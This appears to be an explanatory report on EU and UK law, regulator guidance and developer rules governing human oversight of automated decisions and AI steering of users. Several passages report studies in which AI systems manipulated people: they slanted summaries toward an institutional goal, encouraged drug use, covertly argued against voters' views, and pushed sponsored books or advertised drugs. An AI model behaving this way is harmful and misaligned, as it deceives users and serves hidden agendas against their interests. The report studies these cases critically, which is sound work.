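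A policy of human review isn't enough if nobody carries it out. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. The CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disagrees and plans to appeal. It says its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

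In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends presuming that a process is automated wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The EDPS, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, presents this as good practice, not as an interpretation of the law. One of its examples is software that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the rating.

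### Asking for a human afterwards

Article 22(3) gives people a right to human intervention when a decision is made under the contract or consent exception. According to the legal commentary, somebody must then reconsider the case on its merits and take the person's view into account if the person insists, but the person can't insist on a different result. Choosing from a menu of prewritten objections doesn't count as giving a view.

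One advantage of this kind of review over routine checking is that the applicant can point to the mistake. An officer who processes 60 files a day may not notice that the software has mixed up two people with the same name, but probably will if one of them writes in to say so. But the reviewer starts from a refusal, and the Dutch regulator warns that the first thing people see tends to anchor their judgement, particularly a label such as "potential fraudster". A bank could reduce this problem by giving the file and the applicant's letter to a second officer who doesn't know the result.

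The right under Article 22 doesn't help someone whose application a human has already reviewed, because the law treats that review as giving the same protection. A weak review can therefore leave an applicant worse off than no review if it is just good enough to keep the decision outside Article 22.

### The United Kingdom's test

This problem is more acute in the UK, where the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying which cases do or don't count as meaningful human involvement.

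The new UK law mostly drops the general prohibition for decisions that don't use sensitive data. A lender may let software refuse a loan if it tells the applicant about the decision and lets them respond, reach a human, and contest the result. Human involvement can determine whether a decision is lawful in the EU, but in the UK it more often determines whether the applicant gets these four safeguards.

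In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) points out that the safeguards don't apply once a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influences the outcome. Huq looks for a remedy in the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, in which a minister overruled a council's plans for its grammar schools without finding out whether the plans were workable. The court held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to get the information the decision requires. Huq argues that officials who rely heavily on an AI recommendation should therefore have to inquire into the system's reliability as well as the facts of the case.

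That duty would be useful but limited. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig suspects this standard is too lenient for AI, but Huq thinks it is flexible enough, because the more an official relies on a system, the more they need to know about it. The duty also binds only public authorities, so it wouldn't help someone a bank had turned down.

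Draft guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, sets a fairly demanding standard for human involvement (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). A trained person with power to change the outcome must consider the relevant data in every case before the decision takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions remain automated. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

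According to Chambers, the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk in areas such as credit, employment, education and law enforcement, and Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

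Awareness is a modest requirement. Many shoppers who noticed a chatbot promoting a product still chose it, and a loan officer who has taken a course on automation bias may still defer to the score. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems in these areas if they pose no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers systems meant for

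- a narrow procedural task,
- improving the result of work that a human has already completed,
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it, or
- a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is never exempt from high-risk status, so one that produces credit scores or ranks job applicants by predicted performance remains high-risk even if a person carefully reviews its output.

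"Materially influencing" a decision is different from steering it. Suppose software finds an unpaid court judgment in a loan applicant's file and shows it to the officer, who refuses the loan. The software has informed the officer and materially influenced the outcome. In another case, an assistant summarises a file and puts the unfavourable facts first because the bank wants fewer risky loans, but the officer reads the whole file and approves the loan anyway. The assistant tried to steer the officer but had no influence on the outcome.

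Article 6(3) therefore concerns the effect on the decision, while the distinction between informing and steering concerns how someone shaped the output and who weighs the considerations. Like Article 22, the Act protects applicants, who can be denied a loan because of a false fact as easily as a slanted one.

Summaries are the hardest case. A provider could plausibly call a summary of a long file "preparatory" and so claim the exemption. But when Giannouris and colleagues gave language models an institutional goal, the models changed the order and wording of their summaries while keeping almost all the facts. The provider would have to measure whether such a slant changes officers' decisions, and it has to classify the system before putting it on the market.

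None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. According to Cooley, that regulation entered into force on 27 July. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, such as medical devices.

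### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Recent experiments have mostly measured errors of commission, and their results vary widely.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and US military cadets at West Point did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, so a reviewer who often overrules the software may be adding errors. The cadets were better than the public at resisting bad advice but not noticeably better at accepting good advice.

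*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts judged whether a measurement from tissue samples was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their judgment to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is the 38 new mistakes divided by all 560 assessments. Because that total includes assessments in which the AI was right, the rate among those with wrong advice must have been higher. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them larger.

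*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a 2023 study of mammograms that found much stronger effects. In that study, 27 radiologists rated images alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps combine the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, because neither figure is compared with how radiologists perform alone.

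Part of the difference between the two medical studies may come from when people saw the advice. The tissue experts made an estimate before seeing it, whereas the radiologists saw it along with the image. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes other research which found that people rely less on an AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. It also reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when they make the answer easy to check.

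The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they already thought well of AI.

Laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine recruited online workers who had no stake in the answer. The radiologists don't fit this pattern, since reading mammograms is their job, though no patient depended on these readings. A loan officer's decisions affect real applicants, but the officer also has a queue of files to get through. None of these experiments reproduces months of routine checking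 in which the software is nearly always right.

### A reviewer who agrees 98% of the time

The legal commentary treats a high rate of agreement with automated recommendations as an indication of deference, but not as proof. A regulator might suspect a loan officer who accepts 980 of 1,000 recommendations of rubber-stamping them. But if 980 of the recommendations were right, a perfect reviewer would also have accepted 980.

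If an officer never overrules a correct recommendation, then

$$\text{share overruled} = \text{software's error rate} \times \text{share of errors caught}$$

If each officer at the bank overrules 2% of the system's recommendations, the system could be wrong 2% of the time with officers catching every error, or wrong 10% of the time with officers catching only a fifth of the errors. The bank's records would look the same in either case.

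| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement with the software | 98% | 98% |
| Errors that reach applicants | 0 | 80 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 50 | 10 |

The last row shows how to tell the officers apart. The bank creates 50 files for fictional applicants, gives each a recommendation it knows is wrong, and mixes them into each officer's queue. Officer A catches all 50 and Officer B catches 10.

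The result also allows a rough estimate of the software's error rate. If Officer B catches a fifth of errors and overrules 2% of recommendations, the software is probably wrong about 2% ÷ 0.2 = 10% of the time. Catching 10 out of 50 errors is compatible with a true catch rate of anywhere from about 10% to 34%, which would put the software's error rate between 6% and 20%.

Regulators recommend this kind of test. The Dutch authority compares it to mystery shopping, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes regular "anomaly injections" that don't affect real people, along with records of how often operators detect errors and override the system.

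The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. An officer who catches an obvious error, such as an applicant aged 212, might still miss a plausible but wrong income. The bank should also plant some correct recommendations, because an officer who suspects a test could catch every error by rejecting anything unusual. To detect errors of omission, the bank can add random people whom the software *didn't* flag, as the Dutch regulator suggests. The regulator also warns that heavy monitoring may make reviewers more reluctant to challenge the software.

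Planted errors can't show whether the software steers an officer on cases with no clearly right answer. Officer A might catch every mistake and still follow the software's recommendation on each borderline application, like the specialists in causal inference who mostly adopted an AI agent's choice between two defensible analyses. To find out, the bank would have to compare officers' decisions with and without the recommendation, as suggested earlier for credit scores.

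### Green's objection

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green argues that rules like these do harm as well as failing to help. In a 2022 article, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green examined 41 such policies. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that they mostly can't.
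3. Requiring oversight nevertheless makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt.
4. When it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to be watching.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

The second step is the easiest to dispute. In the West Point comparison, people followed wrong advice in fewer than a tenth of trials, and experts doing their own jobs often show little automation bias. Organisations could also remove the causes of some oversight failures, such as the warnings given to Polish job centre staff. But an organisation can rely on these objections only if it has measured how well its reviewers do, which is the evidence Green is asking for.

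Another reply is that a human reviewer can consider facts that nobody gave the software, such as the dentist's appointment. This is a good argument for keeping a human to deal with exceptions. It doesn't support relying on that person to catch a biased or inaccurate model, which is the use of oversight that Green mainly attacks.

Regulators have conceded much of the argument. The EDPS says in its checklist that oversight is no "silver bullet" and no substitute for sound design, and that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm shouldn't be deployed. The Dutch authority cites warnings by Green and Ben Wagner that reviewers can take the blame for someone else's decision to deploy a bad system.

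The third step is harder to test than the second because it requires knowing which algorithms agencies would have rejected if they couldn't have promised a human reviewer. No experiment described here measures that. The step seems likely to hold in some cases, since "a human makes the final decision" is a natural reply to public concern. Whether the harm from adopting those algorithms outweighs the benefit of the mistakes reviewers catch will vary by system. Researchers could at least estimate that benefit by planting errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch.

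### When the user is the only human

The loan officer, the radiologist and the job centre adviser work for organisations that can train and test them. Someone who asks an assistant which mortgage to take has no organisation to do this. They have complete authority to reject the advice, but often lack the competence and information to judge it.

The law doesn't clearly treat the user as an overseer. In its draft guidance, the ICO classifies a video service's recommendations as solely automated, so the viewer's freedom to watch something else doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. The ICO adds that such recommendations usually aren't significant enough for the rules to apply. According to the legal commentary, however, people aren't "subject to" a decision if they control the result through their own input, as with a search engine. This seems to overstate users' control, since the company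 decides how to rank the results for whatever they type.

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require human oversight of most everyday advice, because it covers only high-risk systems and most such advice isn't high-risk under the Act. Even for high-risk systems, the Act assigns oversight to the organisations that deploy them, and it doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers.

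Chatbot users also have fewer clues than professionals do. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that language models advise on many subjects in the same voice, and that users who can't check the advice on a particular subject can hardly tell good advice from bad. Most shoppers in the bookshop experiment didn't notice that the chatbot was promoting something.

Some of the methods that help professionals could also work for people at home. A borrower could decide first by writing down a budget and a preferred type of mortgage before opening the assistant. They could also ask it about a loan whose terms they already know, as a crude substitute for a planted error. Both checks take effort, though, and people tend to skip checks that do.

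Even a careful borrower sees only their own conversation. If an assistant points 70 of 100 borrowers to the lender that pays commission, when most of them could have had a cheaper loan, each recommendation may look reasonable to the person who receives it. The operator has all 100 conversations and could have someone review a sample. Under the ICO's draft, these spot checks wouldn't make any single recommendation less automated, but they could reveal a pattern that no individual borrower can see.

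## Which laws and company rules address steering itself?

If an assistant steers borrowers towards a lender that pays commission, Article 22 and the rules on human oversight give them little protection, because the borrowers make the choice themselves. Other rules address the influence directly. The strictest is the EU AI Act's ban on some kinds of manipulation, which has applied since February 2025.

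### The ban in Article 5

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in 2025, break Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions. All of them have to hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. Their ability to make an informed decision must be appreciably impaired, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
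4. That behaviour causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness. The usual example is an image flashed too briefly to notice, but the guidelines also list misdirection, drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine a person's free choice, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission's original proposal named only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament had the other two added, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

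Under the guidelines, the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply even if nobody meant to manipulate. A system may have picked up the techniques from its training data, or because human feedback rewarded them. The ban could therefore cover a chatbot like the one that learned to encourage drug use in Williams and colleagues' simulations. The Commission's example is a well-being chatbot that pushes users to exercise without rest or water until someone has a heart attack. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban if the provider took suitable precautions.

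Regulators only have to prove that the technique is likely to change behaviour, not that it already has. They normally consider the average member of the group the system targets, but can look at particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised. The bookshop experiment is good evidence that a persuasive chatbot can change decisions, but a regulator would also have to show that the chatbot left shoppers less able to make an informed choice.

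Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distortion and significant harm, but regulators needn't show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. One example in the guidelines is software that aims advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes. Being heavily in debt can count as a specific situation, but loneliness can't because anybody may be lonely, so a chatbot that exploited it would have to come under Article 5(1)(a).

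### Where the guidelines put persuasion

The ban does not cover "lawful persuasion". According to the European Commission, a persuader is open about the system's objectives, gives accurate and relevant information, and lets people assess it. Persuaders may also appeal to emotion. A manipulator usually works covertly, exploits weaknesses, and gains at the other person's expense. Examples of persuasion include recommendations based on transparent algorithms and on preferences users can control, while an example of manipulation is an advertising system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

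The ban combines several tests that philosophers keep apart: whether the influence is hidden, whether it engages reason, and who benefits. These tests can lead to different conclusions. One example in the guidelines is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, so its method is hidden but its purpose is benign. The Commission allows it because it causes no significant harm, which leaves open whether it manipulates anyone. Being open about a technique isn't a complete defence, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist.

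Another test is whether a practice complies with data protection and consumer law, which counts as a sign that it is lawful persuasion. Compliance is reasonable evidence of good conduct, but the test is less helpful to a company trying to work out where persuasion ends, because it partly refers the company to other laws that have their own vague terms.

### Is the harm threshold too high?

The AI Act doesn't define subliminal techniques, purposefully manipulative techniques, deceptive techniques, vulnerabilities or significant harm. The guidelines explain these terms but don't bind the courts. When the Act was still a draft, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that harm often builds up without any single event serious enough to cross a threshold.

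The European Commission has answered part of that objection. Under its guidelines, regulators should consider cumulative effects, how long the harm lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it reaches and how vulnerable they are. But the guidelines also require that the effect on individuals always be material. If an assistant steered a million readers each to a novel worth €2 less to them than the one they would have picked, the total loss would be €2 million, but the ban almost certainly wouldn't apply.

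There is still a decent case for the harm threshold. "Techniques designed to exploit cognitive biases" describes much ordinary advertising, which the ban might cover if it didn't require harm. Breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission gives this as a reason to read the prohibitions narrowly. Consumer law has no such threshold, so it can deal with smaller harms.

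That last argument works only when somebody is selling something. The assistant that covertly argued against voters' views on basic income for eight weeks sold them nothing, and it would be hard to identify a voter it significantly harmed. If the threshold is wrong anywhere, it is probably in cases like this. The EU's transparency rules for political advertising were written for sponsored messages and don't obviously cover a slant in an assistant's everyday answers.

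### What platforms have to disclose and offer

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their ability to decide freely. It has no harm threshold, but it excludes practices already covered by the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, and those two laws cover a lot. *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a policy brief by the German consumer affairs advisers SVR Verbraucherfragen, uses Article 25 as an example of a law too unclear to enforce well.

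Article 25 also applies only to platforms, meaning services that store what users provide and share it with the public. Social networks and marketplaces qualify, but a bookshop that sells only its own stock doesn't, and a chatbot that writes private answers probably doesn't either.

Under Article 27, platforms must state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, which few people read. They must explain which criteria matter most and why, and how users can change them. The rule doesn't restrict which criteria a platform chooses, so a platform may rank videos by how long it expects them to keep people watching, as long as it discloses this.

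Article 38 goes further for the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed. This gives users a real alternative, but the experiment on X suggests that switching the algorithm off may not undo its influence. A marketplace can also steer users without profiling them, for example by showing every visitor the same paid-for titles first, and this complies with Article 38.

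### Consumer law

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers shops, platforms and chatbots. It bans misleading and aggressive practices if they are likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't, and its annex lists practices that are always unfair.

Several features of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive make it suitable for regulating steering. The European Commission notes that, under the case law, even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. In a 2024 case about the lender Compass Banca, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's judgement. Traders also can't hide the commercial purpose of what they say, and the directive's annex forbids them from presenting search results without disclosing any payment for a higher ranking.

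Britain's competition authority published guidance in March 2026 confirming that consumer law applies to businesses' AI agents. Ashurst's *Free agent?* reports that the authority can fine businesses up to 10% of their global turnover.

Steering is hard to prove because a shopper sees only one conversation, in which nothing looks wrong. A policy brief by the DSA Observatory (2026) therefore proposes shifting the burden of proof, so that once there is some indication of an unfair practice, the trader would have to explain it and hand over the relevant evidence. Audits could provide that indication, for instance by showing that a shop's assistant attaches caveats almost exclusively to unsponsored books.

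### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, a regulation that would replace the directive and apply directly in every member state. It would keep the existing bans and add rules on deceptive interfaces, addictive design, personalisation and influencers.

Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act resembles Article 25 of the DSA but would close a gap by covering every trader with an online interface, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The proposal would add ten deceptive designs to the list of practices that are always banned, and the Commission could add more without new legislation. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) mentions false claims that a product has almost sold out among the targets. In large cross-border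 cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, which Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026). Consumer law could then apply to a feed that steers people into another hour of scrolling, even if they buy nothing.

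For autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI, however, the main remedy is an off switch. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) criticises this, arguing that companies, not users, should have to act. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt businesses and the consumer experience. Yet among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in. If defaults influence pension savers, they presumably also influence people watching videos, so leaving these features on by default is itself a nudge.

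The proposal recognises that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable, but its wording, as quoted by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, requires a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement, so a tired shopper might not qualify. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising omits it.

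The newest part concerns agents that make contracts for people. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* ("The European Commission has presented a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act"), describes three settings that users would have to choose between when they first use one:

- approve every contract,
- approve only certain kinds, for instance those above a price limit, or
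- approve nothing and let the agent buy on its own.

There is also a duty to give information, meant to keep shopping agents from becoming "double agents" that serve someone other than the customer. The legal scholar Christoph Busch thinks the proposal fills gaps left by the DSA and the AI Act, including the one for shopping agents (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026, *Digitalregeln*, "Digital rules"). Choosing a setting gives users control over whether the agent buys, but less control over which options it shows them, so someone who approves every purchase may still be choosing from a slanted shortlist.

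None of this is law yet. Parliament and the member states still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. According to Busch and colleagues' timetable, they would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

In the 2025 book *Manipulation*, Cass Sunstein argues that people have a more general right not to be manipulated. He treats manipulation as a kind of trickery that doesn't respect people's capacity for reflective choice.

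People can object to manipulation on grounds of autonomy or welfare, and neither objection depends on the other. The autonomy objection is that manipulators treat people as objects to be operated. The welfare objection is that people usually know more about their own situation than a manipulator does, so replacing their judgement with the manipulator's tends to leave them worse off. This second objection is weaker against a system that has years of data on a person, though data that predicts what someone will click on doesn't necessarily show what is good for them.

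Sunstein is more cautious about turning this moral right into a legal one, because a statute that banned all manipulation would be vague and would cover too much, including some flirting and a lot of politics. He would start with particular practices, above all those that take people's money or time without their real agreement, which he compares to theft. The EU's blacklists already work roughly this way. They are easy to enforce, but they cover only tricks that someone has already thought of, and an assistant trained on sales may find one that isn't listed.

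### What developers tell their models

Companies that build assistants also publish their own rules, which are in some ways stricter than the law. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, said that the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis or by concealing relevant facts. They also told models not to treat OpenAI's revenue as a goal.

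The Model Spec's rule against having an agenda "of its own" is aimed at the model rather than at the business deploying it. A model that slants its answers because a bookshop instructed it to is pursuing the bookshop's agenda. Other parts of the Model Spec still apply, notably a default rule against misleading users by deliberate omission.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models addresses that case more directly. Businesses may restrict and adjust what Claude does but may not turn it against the users it is talking to, for example by having it create false urgency. Claude may influence people through evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It may not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. The constitution also includes a rough test, which is that if Claude would be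 uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This test is close to the hidden-influence account of manipulation, but it depends on Claude's willingness to disclose the influence rather than on what the user notices.

When OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what the model says. Anthropic said the following month that it would keep Claude free of advertising. OpenAI's promise is stricter than a labelling rule because it covers the answers as well as the advertisements, but it is also harder to verify. In the test of medical questions described earlier, a clearly labelled drug advertisement made models choose the advertised drug more often, so separation on the screen isn't enough to prevent influence if the model reads the advertisement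 before it answers.

Both companies can revise these documents at any time, and a written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. All five models in the bookshop experiment pushed sponsored titles when told to.

### The five book answers under each rule

The table applies these rules to the five answers about a novel for the train. It assumes, as before, that the operator chose the sponsored answers to sell books and didn't label them. The DSA column also assumes that the shop is a marketplace. The verdicts are inferences from the wording of the rules, since no court has considered such a case.

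| Answer | AI Act ban | DSA | Consumer law today | Digital Fairness Act | Developers' rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | Allowed | Allowed if the shop explains the order | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sponsored-first list | Harm too small | Needs a label and an explanation of the order | Probably banned | Probably banned | Unclear |
| Reasoned recommendation | Allowed | Allowed if the shop explains its criteria | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
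| One-sided pitch | Harm too small | Needs a label | Probably banned for hiding the payment | Probably banned for the same reason | Against the rules, at least by default |
| False scarcity claim | Harm too small | Left to consumer law | Banned | Banned by name | Against the rules |

Adding a "Sponsored" label changes most of the doubtful entries. The sponsored-first list becomes lawful under every column, and most of the one-sided pitch very likely does too. The shop has disclosed its commercial purpose, every sentence is true, and traders are generally free to praise some of their goods more than others. A regulator could still argue that the flat descriptions of the other eight books are misleading in their overall presentation, or that the assistant's wording is part of a manipulative interface, though neither argument is certain to succeed.

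Only the developers' own rules, then, clearly forbid the labelled pitch, and a reader can't normally enforce them. A consumer authority perhaps could if the company had publicly and firmly committed to them, because breaking such a commitment can be a misleading practice. The lack of a clear legal ban matters because labels had so little effect in the bookshop experiment.

Laws and company rules are even harder to apply to subtler methods, such as openly mixing poorly matched items into the recommendations or steering users through the choice of questions, because these methods don't require false statements or slanted descriptions.

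The same pitch can fall under the AI Act when the stakes are high enough. If the assistant recommended loans, and its warm paragraph about the sponsored lender kept a borrower from noticing a loan that cost €8,000 less, a regulator could call the paragraph misdirection and the €8,000 significant financial harm. The regulator would still need evidence that the pitch had impaired the borrower's decision, and the operator would hold nearly all of that evidence.
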